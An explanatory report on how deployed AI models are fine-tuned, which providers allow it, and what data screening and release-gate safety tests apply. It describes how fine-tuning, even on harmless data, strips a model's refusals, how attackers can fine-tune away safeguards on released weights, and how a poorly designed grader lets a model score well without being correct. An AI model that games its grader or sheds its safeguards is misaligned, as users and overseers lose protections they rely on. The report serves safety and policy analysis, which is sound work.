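# Fine-tuning of deployed AI models: who may do it and what safety tests apply

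## What is fine-tuning of a deployed model, and why does it need its own rules?

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller dataset or with a reward signal. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Businesses use it to get a house style, a fixed output format or better results in a narrow field. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that drew on more than 100 experts, mentions its use in legal drafting, medical note-taking and support for minority languages.

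Developers fine-tune their own models before launch. After launch, someone else may train the finished model again, and up to four parties then have a part in the result. The developer built and safety-tested the original model, as it was before anyone else fine-tuned it. The hosting platform runs the model on its computers. The customer chooses the training data and deploys the fine-tuned model, and the end user types questions into it, perhaps without knowing that a customer has altered it. The developer and the platform can be the same company or different ones. For example, OpenAI developed GPT-4o, but Microsoft told customers that from April 2026 only Microsoft would offer fine-tuning for GPT-4o.

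The extra training in fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards that the developer measured in the original model, so the developer's safety test results may not apply to the fine-tuned model that the end user talks to.

### Weights, refusals and filters

A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers of this kind. A training procedure sets them by trial and correction in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses an enormous body of text and gives the model its broad knowledge. The second, post-training, shapes how the model behaves.

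Most safety training happens in that second stage. Human annotators rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. If annotators consistently rate a polite refusal above instructions for making a bomb, the model learns to refuse such requests. This tendency to refuse is spread through the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. An engineer therefore can't lock it separately before handing the model over, and anything that changes the weights can change the refusals too.

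Other safeguards sit outside the model. A filter checks what goes in or comes out, and can block it whatever the model itself would have said. These safeguards can differ even when the model is the same. In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of what it says is the same underlying model: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of approved organisations. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects one, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards for Mythos 5. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that the company kept separate general and restricted versions when it updated both models.

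Fine-tuning affects these two layers differently. It can erode a model's refusals because they are encoded in the weights, which fine-tuning changes. It doesn't affect a filter that the platform runs separately, so the filter can still catch harmful requests after the model has stopped refusing them. But the filter catches only what it was built to recognise, and only while it is switched on.

### How fine-tuning works

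**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on prompts paired with the answers the customer wants. An insurer might pair 500 letters from policyholders with the replies its best claims handlers sent. Training then makes the model more likely to write similar replies. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of only ten examples and recommends starting with 50.

**Preference optimisation** trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In an example from OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide, a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer gives the forecast with high and low temperatures, and the other says only that it is not particularly cold. Microsoft (2026) contrasts this method with supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model "what to say". OpenAI's version has a setting, between 0 and 2, for how closely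 the new model should stick to its earlier behaviour.

**Reinforcement fine-tuning** replaces fixed answers with a grader, a program that scores the model's answers. In OpenAI's example, a fictional company wants a model that answers questions about its security policy. Half of the score depends on choosing the right label (yes, no or needs review), and half is another model's rating of the explanation, from 0 to 1. An answer with the right label and an explanation rated 0.5 earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The platform samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader is poorly designed, the model can learn to score well without being correct.

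**Low-rank adaptation**, or LoRA, is a cheaper way of carrying out any of this training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained a small add-on. Where the model has a large grid of weights W₀, the add-on is the product of two thin grids, B and A, and the model computes with the sum:

W = W₀ + BA

In GPT-3 such a grid can measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers. If B has only four columns and A only four rows, together they hold 98,304 numbers. Hu and colleagues applied this to selected grids in GPT-3 and cut the file that records one customisation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would then need about 354 gigabytes of storage instead of 35 terabytes, which helps to explain how one platform can serve many customers' versions of the same model.

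The add-on can change the model's behaviour even though the original weights are frozen, because the model runs on the sum of those weights and the add-on, BA. A small BA can be enough to change what the model refuses. Deleting the add-on restores the original model.

### Hosted fine-tuning and released weights

Customers can fine-tune a model in one of two ways. In the first, hosted fine-tuning, the training runs on the provider's computers. The customer uploads data through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another, and receives the name of a new model to call, but never the model's weights. Under Microsoft's terms for one of its services, which are typical, the customer has exclusive use of the fine-tuned model and can delete it at any time, but cannot download it.

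Because the platform holds the weights, it can refuse to train on a dataset, refuse to deploy the result, or stop serving it later. It may stop for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI, for example, is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning platform and will keep customers' fine-tuned models running only until it retires the models underneath them. The platform can also monitor use, but only if someone keeps the traffic and examines it. For its most capable class of models, Anthropic requires all traffic to be retained for 30 days, partly so that it can spot attacks spread across many requests, although this means business customers give up some privacy.

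When a developer releases a model's weights, it publishes the model's parameters for download, and anyone with suitable hardware can alter and run them. An insurer that handles medical records could train and run the model on its own machines without sending claimants' files to another company. Researchers can examine the model directly, and organisations that could not afford to train one from scratch can adapt it. However, the developer can no longer see how people change or use the model.

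The developer also loses the ability to take the model back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but anyone who already has a copy keeps it. The developer also cannot make users install a corrected version. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models with released weights, OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune away the models' refusals, and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. It added that some businesses would have to build their own versions of the safeguards that OpenAI puts around the models in its hosted products. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the matter as an international issue because the release is irreversible and the safeguards are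 relatively easy to remove.

The two routes overlap a little in practice, because a customer can fine-tune a model with released weights on a rented cloud service, which can impose its own checks. A customer who dislikes those checks can download the weights and train elsewhere, which is impossible if the developer has kept the weights private.

### One hosted job from start to finish

Suppose a motor insurer wants an assistant to draft replies to people making claims. The insurer gathers 2,000 old letters with the replies its staff sent, removes names and policy numbers, and sets 200 pairs aside for its own testing. It puts the other 1,800 pairs in a file, one per line, and uploads the file to the platform. It then picks an original model and a training method and starts the job.

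Before training begins, the platform may check the customer's data file for prohibited content. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the check finds such material above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. An insurer's file could fail even with no harmful intent, because claim letters describe road accidents and injuries. The insurer would then have to edit the file and try again.

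The platform then trains the model on the examples, often going through them several times. Along the way it saves checkpoints, which are usable copies of the model at different points in training. In supervised jobs, OpenAI saves one after each full pass and keeps the last three. If training goes on too long and the third pass teaches the assistant to recite old letters word for word, the insurer can go back to the copy from the second.

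The fine-tuned model must then pass a test, called the release gate, before anyone can use it. OpenAI assesses the model in 13 categories of potential harm and blocks deployment if too many examples fail in any category. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and rejects it if the rate of harmful answers exceeds thresholds that the customer cannot change. These tests don't cover whether the insurer's assistant states the right excess or promises payments that the policy excludes. The insurer can use the 200 reserved letters to help check both, and OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations even when a model has passed the gate.

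Once the model passes its tests, the insurer connects it to its website and policyholders begin to use it. The platform and the insurer now share the monitoring. The platform can filter prompts and answers and look for patterns of abuse in the traffic, while the insurer hears the complaints. Neither necessarily learns what the other knows, and a policyholder who receives a bad answer may not be able to tell whether the fault lies in the original model or in the insurer's training data. The arrangement ends when the insurer deletes its model or the platform retires the original. If the platform retires the original, the insurer must fine-tune a replacement, and the old test results do not carry over to it.

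### The tested model and the model in use

Testers commonly check a model's safeguards with a refusal test, which counts how often the model declines a set of harmful requests. Developers have published such results when releasing model weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on OpenAI's preparations for releasing its own weights, says these tests are useful but have a key flaw, which is that they examine the model as released, while an attacker may use an altered copy. Hosted fine-tuning can also produce a model that differs from the one tested, even when the customer is not an attacker.

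Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that ten harmful training examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 answer a wide range of harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that some newer models complied with most harmful requests after training only on harmless datasets. The insurer in the example could therefore end up with a less safe assistant than the one the developer tested, even without intending any harm.

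Rules written for ordinary use do not handle fine-tuning well. Ordinary customers of a hosted model share one set of weights, so the developer can test those weights at length and fix a weakness once for everybody when someone finds it. Each fine-tuning job, however, creates another model. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran an external bug bounty in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours trying to defeat its classifiers. A platform probably could not devote that much human effort to every customer's job, so the safety check before release has to be quick and largely automatic. It therefore matters how much such a check can detect.

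The customer may want fine-tuning to change some of what the model refuses. For example, the original model might refuse to process a frank description of a crash injury or answer a question about how staged accidents work. Refusing such harmless requests is called over-refusal, and an insurer has good reason to train it away. Counting every lost refusal as damage would therefore block useful models, but a test still has to catch the lost refusals that are real failures.

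Responsibility is also hard to assign. The developer knows how to test for dangerous behaviour, but the insurer chose the new training data and probably has no AI safety staff. In a hosted job, the platform can examine the training file and the finished model before anyone uses it. If the weights are released, there may be no platform to do these checks, so the developer's last dependable chance to find out what fine-tuning could do to its model is before it publishes the weights.

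## Who may fine-tune which models today?

Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. In mid-2026, the large developers that kept the weights of their best models private did not publicly offer to fine-tune those models for customers. Their hosted fine-tuning services covered only older or smaller models, and OpenAI was closing its service.

Whether a business may use a hosted fine-tuning service depends mostly on whether it pays and, increasingly, on whether it was already a customer before a cut-off date. Its purpose hardly matters until a job begins, when the platform's usage policies and safety checks apply.

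### OpenAI's wind-down

In 2024 almost any business could fine-tune GPT‑4o, one of OpenAI's best models. OpenAI offered training to developers on every paid tier for $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words), according to its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). One early customer, Cosine, trained the model on examples of software engineers at work and built a coding assistant. In 2025 OpenAI was still telling businesses that an ordinary GPT model was like a shop-bought suit and fine-tuning was "the tailored option", as the journalist Sawers recalls in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (2026).

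OpenAI has since set three dates for closing the service:

- On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one.
- On 2 July 2026, it also shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers.

Suppose the motor insurer trained its claims assistant at OpenAI in 2025 and then did not use it for the first half of 2026. It could still have trained a new model in May, but would have lost that access in July. A competitor that used its fine-tuned model every week could still train another one in December.

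OpenAI shuts down the fine-tuned models themselves on a different schedule, retiring each one together with its original model. Its *Deprecations* page gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would follow on 14 January 2027. In July, a developer had worked out which chat models would remain after the shutdowns announced by then, in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Those four were the only ones marked as supporting fine-tuning.

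After 14 January 2027, no self-serve fine-tuned model will run on OpenAI's standard API. A customer who trains a model on 6 January will have about eight days to use it. OpenAI gave only three months' notice of the shutdown, although its policy sets a minimum of six for generally available models. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI cited neither.

OpenAI's schedule may have exceptions. OpenAI tells developers that they can sometimes keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity (computing power reserved for them), but it makes no specific promise about fine-tuned versions. The schedule also covers only self-serve jobs, which customers start without negotiating with OpenAI, so a large customer might still arrange custom training privately.

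It is unclear whether OpenAI customers can still fine-tune GPT-4o. Microsoft had announced that it alone would offer GPT-4o fine-tuning from April 2026, but in July the forum developer's list still marked the model as supporting fine-tuning at OpenAI. Reinforcement fine-tuning is probably no longer available at OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, listed only one OpenAI model for it, o4-mini, and OpenAI scheduled that model for shutdown in October.

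OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models that retire in January. But according to Sawers, OpenAI has confirmed that it will add no new models to the fine-tuning platform, so the insurer could not retrain its assistant on Luna. It would have to put its house style into the prompt or take its 1,800 training letters to another provider. It would also need a new way to compare the old assistant with the new one, because OpenAI scheduled Evals, the tool customers used to test their models, to shut down on 30 November 2026.

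The reason OpenAI gave developers by email was that it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, it wrote, and "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". OpenAI gave no safety reason in the passages that Sawers quotes or in its public schedule. A user in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, another thread on the company's forum, guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, but offered no evidence.

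The stated reason is plausible, but demand has clearly not disappeared. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. That is few customers for a company of Microsoft's size, but they were heavy users. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools, told Sawers's readers of a similar split, in which a few specialist firms train models more than ever while most engineers now work on the prompts and tools around a model.

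Some developers who still want to fine-tune models will go elsewhere. One developer on OpenAI's forum planned to try Mistral, Chinese or open-source models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again.

### Microsoft's separate timetable and roles

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Foundry, its cloud platform for building AI applications, and decides for itself how long customers can fine-tune them there. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed seven OpenAI models with private weights. GPT-4o and the three GPT-4.1 models supported supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, GPT-4o mini supported only supervised fine-tuning, and o4-mini and GPT-5 supported reinforcement fine-tuning.

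GPT-5 was the newest of these and the hardest to get. Its listed status was "private preview", a trial for selected customers, but in a round-up dated 30 May, Microsoft described it as "gated GA" (general availability). Microsoft had apparently ended the trial but was still deciding which customers to admit. GPT-5 is also no longer current. OpenAI will shut it down on its own API on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol in its place.

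The same original model can stay available for fine-tuning and use much longer at Microsoft than at OpenAI. Microsoft plans to accept training jobs for GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027 and to run the resulting models until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI's shutdown date. In a post on Microsoft's blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) promised existing customers that they could train those two models until at least the end of September 2026 and use the results until 31 March 2027. New customers had until 31 March 2026 to sign up. The post also invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data and reuse their existing code, although they could not bring their fine-tuned models.

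When Microsoft is phasing out a model, it treats a customer as existing only if the cloud subscription they are using has deployed that version of the model before. A new subscription doesn't inherit access from an older one in the same organisation, so two departments of one insurer could have different rights to the same model. Fine-tuned models also have their own retirement dates.

Foundry also separates permission to train a model from permission to deploy it. A Foundry User may run a fine-tuning job, but only a Foundry Owner may deploy the result. At the insurer, a data analyst could train the claims assistant, and a manager would then have to release it to policyholders. Before the release, the company can ask what the training changed and who has tested it.

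Separating the roles is a fairly weak control because the customer decides who holds each one. A small firm can make the same person User and Owner, and Microsoft lets customers create a custom role that combines the permissions. An Owner can also switch on automatic deployment before training starts, so that the model goes into service as soon as the job succeeds, without a colleague having to review it. The separation helps organisations that want a second person to review their models, but it does little to stop an organisation that wants to misuse one. It also doesn't affect whether Microsoft's own safety tests work.

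A customer can copy a fine-tuned OpenAI model's checkpoints between subscriptions in Microsoft's cloud, and can also fine-tune the model again. After several rounds of fine-tuning, the deployed model may differ noticeably from the original that OpenAI tested.

### Google, Anthropic and Amazon

Google offers fine-tuning through the service formerly named Vertex AI, now part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. In evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed four models for supervised fine-tuning: Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google offered as a preview. By November, Google Cloud was also describing preference and reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini. For reinforcement fine-tuning, customers can combine up to 16 scoring rules, including a program they write.

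Google's advice to customers is close to OpenAI's reasoning. It tells them to start with prompts and fine-tune only if prompting falls short, preferably with at least 100 examples. But Google still sells fine-tuning, so better prompting has not forced every provider to follow OpenAI's decision to close its service.

Google used to be unusual in letting customers fine-tune its best model. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute assessed Google on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which customers could also fine-tune. In July 2026 it assessed Google on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not on the list of models open to fine-tuning. Customers could still fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was no longer Google's best model.

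Anthropic's offer is much smaller. Customers can fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. This entry did not change between the institute's two editions, although Anthropic's leading model went from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7 in that time. Amazon also advertised fine-tuning as a feature of its own Nova models when it launched them in December 2024.

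### Models with released weights

Most large developers have released the weights of at least one model. Anthropic was the only one of the nine companies in the July 2026 index with no such release listed. The releases include OpenAI's gpt-oss models, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok 1. Alibaba keeps its strongest Qwen model private but publishes the weights of others from the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series.

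The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai and the French company Mistral have released the weights of the best model the index assessed from each: DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3. Customers can fine-tune these models without an account or approval. The practical limit is the expensive hardware needed to train and run large models.

A customer without that hardware can pay someone else to do the training. Microsoft's May list included public previews of four models with released weights: Ministral-3B from Mistral, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Microsoft did not offer these under its standard training tier, which keeps a customer's data in a chosen region. An insurer whose claimants' data must stay in Europe could train GPT-4.1 in Microsoft's Swedish data centre, but could not get the same guarantee for Qwen. Google also trains its own released models for customers,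 and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists four sizes of Gemma 4.

Some services give customers more freedom than this. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, launched one named Tinker in October 2025. Customers write their own training procedure, the company runs it on its computers using low-rank adaptation, and customers can download the resulting add-on. Tinker therefore combines features of both routes, because the company can refuse a job but loses control of the add-on once a customer downloads it.

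### The Future of Life Institute's indicator

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collects much of this information for an indicator called "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning". The indicator is meant to assess whether companies have safeguards that stop fine-tuning from removing a model's built-in safety measures. The evidence is mostly about whether a company keeps the weights of its best model private and which models it lets customers fine-tune. It also includes anything the company has published about protections. If a company has published nothing about fine-tuning or releasing a model, the institute treats both as unavailable to the public.

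The entries are brief but show who controls the weights. Those for Anthropic and Google state that "Safety mitigations are in place" for hosted fine-tuning, but they give no test results for fine-tuned models, such as how often a fine-tuned Gemini or Claude model still refuses harmful requests. The entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral record no tamper-resistant safeguards, which are protections designed to survive changes to the weights.

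The institute's explanation of the indicator also overstates the safety of hosted fine-tuning. The institute describes supervised fine-tuning on a company's platform as preserving "core safety guardrails", but GPT-3.5 lost many of its refusals when fine-tuned, even though it was available only as a hosted model.

The fine-tuning indicator also has no grade of its own. It is one of nine in the Current Harms category, alongside safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy and military use. Reviewers grade the category as a whole and choose how much weight to give each indicator. In July 2026 Anthropic got a B- and Mistral an F, but those grades don't show how much fine-tuning counted.

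The indicator is more useful for following changes in access. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's leading model changed from Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are public, to Muse Spark, whose weights are private. Mistral, which released the weights of its leading model, joined the index, so the number of companies doing this stayed at three. Other changes are only in wording. For example, the July edition dropped the December edition's remark that OpenAI's gpt-oss models had no tamper-resistant safeguards, but the copies people had already downloaded were no harder to alter than before.

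### Access by model

| Original model | Method | Who qualifies | Can the customer export the weights? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini; possibly GPT-4o and 4o mini | Supervised, preference | Existing customers who met the May and July 2026 conditions; ends 6 January 2027 | No | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Microsoft: GPT-4.1, 4.1 mini and 4.1 nano | Supervised, preference | Foundry customers | No | Microsoft, May 2026 |
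| Microsoft: GPT-4o and 4o mini | Supervised; preference for GPT-4o only | Customers from before April 2026; training may end at any time after September 2026 | No | davevoutila, February 2026 |
| Microsoft: o4-mini | Reinforcement | Foundry customers | No | Microsoft, May 2026 |
| Microsoft: GPT-5 | Reinforcement | Customers whom Microsoft admits | No | Microsoft, May 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview) | Supervised; preference and reinforcement for some Gemini models | Google Cloud customers | No | Future of Life Institute, June 2026; Google Cloud, November 2026 |
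| Anthropic: Claude 3 Haiku | Supervised | Amazon Bedrock customers | No | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
| Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, hosted by Microsoft | Supervised | Foundry customers, in public preview | The original weights are public | Microsoft, May 2026 |
| Gemma 4, hosted by Google | Supervised | Google Cloud customers | The original weights are public | Google Cloud, 2026 |
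| DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3, downloaded | Any | Anyone with suitable hardware | Yes | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |

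## What checks does a fine-tuning job pass before the model can be used?

OpenAI and Microsoft both screen a fine-tuning job's training file and then test the finished model. Google and Amazon document much less testing at these stages, although both describe automated checks on models already in use.

### Data screening

When a customer uploads a file, Microsoft first checks its format. The file must be smaller than 512 MB. Microsoft then screens it for harmful content.

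Microsoft's screening covers violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. In its notes on a related testing tool, Microsoft defines violent content as descriptions of weapons and language about physical actions intended to hurt, damage or kill. By that definition, an insurer's letter about an accidental collision should pass, but one about a driver beaten with a wheel brace might not. Microsoft doesn't say how severe the content must be for a job to fail.

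If the data fails, the customer receives a message that it "failed RAI checks" (RAI stands for responsible AI). Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, quoted a message about a GPT-4o job that had failed for violence. The message also had a field for the harmful lines in each category, which would help a customer find what to remove. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails at this stage.

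OpenAI's message, which a customer quoted in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on the company's forum, is less specific. OpenAI said it blocked the file either because too many of its examples violated the usage policies or because the file was an attempt to make the model produce outputs that violate them. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates a few bad examples, but it gave no number. The second reason concerns the likely result of the training, so it could apply to a file whose examples look acceptable individually. The customer added that OpenAI had accepted the same file for GPT-3.5, so the screening may depend on which model is being fine-tuned.

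According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, the screening begins when the customer starts a job, not when they upload the file, and takes longer for large files. OpenAI screens both the training file, which can hold up to 50,000 examples, and the smaller file that the customer sets aside for testing. Once a file has passed, the customer can use it again without waiting.

### OpenAI's release gate

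A customer's job log from February 2026, posted in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, shows that the release check ran after training. The customer started a supervised job on GPT-4.1 mini at 15:31. By 16:18 training had finished and OpenAI had created the new model. The next log entry was "Evaluating model against our usage policies". The evaluation was named refusals_v3, which suggests it was the third version of a test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

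This evaluation ran into an internal error. OpenAI's system retried it at 16:29 and 16:59, and then the job failed. Nothing in the log indicated that the model had broken a policy. In May, a customer reported the same failure with two other models in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*. The fine-tuned model already existed by then, and the customer asked whether it was usable but got no answer. OpenAI therefore seems to withhold models it cannot finish testing, although its guides don't cover this case.

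The evaluation probably runs one category at a time, because customers in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* received error messages that named hate, illicit or sexual content. All three are among the 13 categories that OpenAI lists for its release gate. The table compares those 13 with Microsoft's four, though the matches are approximate.

| OpenAI category | What it covers | Closest Microsoft category |
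|---|---|---|
| Advice | Advice or guidance that violates OpenAI's policies | None |
| Illicit | Advice or instructions on committing illicit acts, such as shoplifting | None |
| Propaganda | Praise or assistance for an ideology, where this violates policy | None |
| Sensitive; highly sensitive | Data of these kinds, where it violates policy | None |
| Hate; hate/threatening | Hatred based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability; the same with violence or serious harm | Hate and unfairness |
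| Harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | Violence, in part |
| Self-harm/instructions; self-harm/intent | Encouragement or instructions; a speaker's stated intention to self-harm | Self-harm |
| Sexual; sexual/minors | Content meant to arouse; any sexual content involving someone under 18 | Sexual content |
| Violence | Depictions of death, violence or physical injury | Violence |

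Some of these definitions depend on policies set out elsewhere. An insurer, for example, can't tell from the phrase "sensitive data that violates our policies" whether a claimant's medical history would count. The violence category is broad enough to include an ordinary description of a crash injury, and OpenAI does not explain how it treats a business that needs such descriptions.

OpenAI sets a separate pass threshold for each of the thirteen categories and blocks a model that fails any one of them. The customer gets a message naming the failed categories and can find more details in the job's events, a running record of the job. OpenAI suggests using these results to decide what to change in the training data. It also refers customers to its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, for rules and examples.

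If a customer pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job, OpenAI saves a copy of the partly trained model and puts it through the normal safety screening before the customer can use it. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also tests each checkpoint it saves during a supervised fine-tuning job.

### Microsoft's release gate

When it announced fine-tuning for GPT-4, Microsoft said it had added checks partly to stop people from adapting powerful models for malicious purposes. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations to test for the same four categories as the data screening. It tests original models the same way.

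When a model fails, Microsoft tells the customer which categories it failed and advises them to review the training data and resubmit the job. Microsoft does not charge for the failed training run.

The gate's thresholds are separate from the settings of the content filter that later checks prompts and answers. If the insurer had set a more permissive filter so that its assistant could discuss injuries, its fine-tuned model would still have to meet the standard thresholds.

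Microsoft runs the evaluation in a private workspace for each customer and does not store the training data for it. The only result it logs is whether the model is deployable. This protects the customer's data, but an auditor could not tell from that record whether the model had passed easily or only just.

This description names GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Microsoft's newer documents are less detailed. In privacy documentation expanded in October 2025, Microsoft confirms that it evaluates fine-tuned models for harmful responses and logs only the verdict, but it doesn't repeat the list of categories or say whether the thresholds have changed.

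Microsoft also tests models from paused jobs. When a customer pauses training, for example because the model is not improving, Microsoft creates a checkpoint that the customer can deploy once the safety evaluations are complete. At first, customers could pause only jobs on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Muralidharan (2025) announced in *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning* that customers could now pause jobs on other models too.

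Whether a fine-tuned GPT-5 model must pass a safety test is less clear. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, which covers o4-mini and GPT-5, describes no such test. The automatic evaluations it describes during training use the customer's own data and grader, so they measure how well the model does its task. Microsoft automatically pauses reinforcement fine-tuning jobs when training costs reach $5,000, and the customer can then deploy the latest checkpoint. If the general rule for paused jobs applies, that checkpoint must pass the safety evaluations first.

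The detailed account of the checks also covers only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't show what tests Microsoft runs on a fine-tuned version of Qwen or Llama.

### Google and Amazon

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* covers the process from choosing a model to sending prompts to the tuned version. It does not mention screening the training data for harmful content or a safety test that the model must pass. When training ends, the job's status changes to "Succeeded" and the customer can try the model. Google may run checks that the guide doesn't describe.

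Google offers to evaluate a tuned model automatically, but this is optional and the customer chooses what to measure. Google's sample code trains Gemini 3.5 Flash and measures fluency. As an alternative, Google Cloud describes looking at training statistics, such as how often the model correctly predicted the next word or part of a word. The insurer could use these results to judge whether its assistant writes like its claims staff, but not whether the assistant has become more willing to help with fraud.

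*Submit a model customization job for fine-tuning*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also gives mostly practical instructions. Customers choose a model, name the new version, and select encryption and network settings. None of these steps is a safety test. As at Microsoft, customers can start from a model that someone has already fine-tuned.

### How a refusal test works

OpenAI and Microsoft do not publish the full design of the checks a fine-tuned model must pass before release. However, refusal tests generally have the same parts, and Microsoft documents a refusal-testing tool that customers can run on their own AI applications.

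The tester begins with a set of harmful requests, usually sorted by category. People or a model can write them. In Microsoft's tool, a version of GPT-4o that Microsoft fine-tuned to act as an attacker sends requests to the customer's application, either as single questions or in a longer conversation.

The tester then collects the model's answers. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but Google Cloud warns that answers can vary slightly even when it is set to zero. Testers can account for this variation by collecting several answers to each request.

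They must also decide which standing instructions to give the model before each request. Microsoft tells customers to use the same instructions after fine-tuning as in the training data, because the model might not perform as expected with different ones. A test of the insurer's assistant should therefore include the instructions the insurer will use.

Next, a judge labels each answer. Human experts can do this, but a platform that tests every customer's model needs something faster, so it typically uses a model as the judge. In Microsoft's tool, another GPT-4o model gives each answer a risk label from "very low" to "high", with a reason. Microsoft runs its safety evaluators on its own hosted models, so the customer doesn't need to provide a judge.

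The tester can now calculate the harmful compliance rate, H, for each category:

H = C / N

N is the number of harmful requests in the test, and C is the number that the model answered as asked. If the tester collected several answers to each request, C and N count answers instead. The effect of fine-tuning is the difference between the two models:

ΔH = H(fine-tuned) − H(original)

Suppose a tester sends the same 200 requests about illicit acts to GPT-4.1 mini and to the insurer's fine-tuned version. The original model complies with 4 (2%) and the fine-tuned model with 30 (15%), so fine-tuning raised the harmful compliance rate by 13 percentage points. The tester also needs to use the same settings and judge for both models, because otherwise the difference might come from the test.

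Separate rates for each category show serious problems that an overall rate can hide. If a test has 100 requests in each of 13 categories and the model complies with 26 requests, all about illicit acts, its overall compliance rate is only 2%, but its rate in that category is 26%.

The thresholds that OpenAI and Microsoft describe apply to the fine-tuned model's own results, and neither company mentions comparing these with the original model's. Such a comparison could change the decision. With a threshold of 5%, a model whose rate rose from 0.5% to 4% would pass, while one whose rate rose from 4.5% to 5.5% would fail, even though training changed its behaviour much less.

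The harmful compliance rate also differs from the share of requests that the model did not refuse, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful. If someone asks the insurer's assistant how to make a weapon, for example, it might reply with a polite letter asking for a policy number. The letter would fail a test that checks only for refusals but pass one that checks for harmful content.

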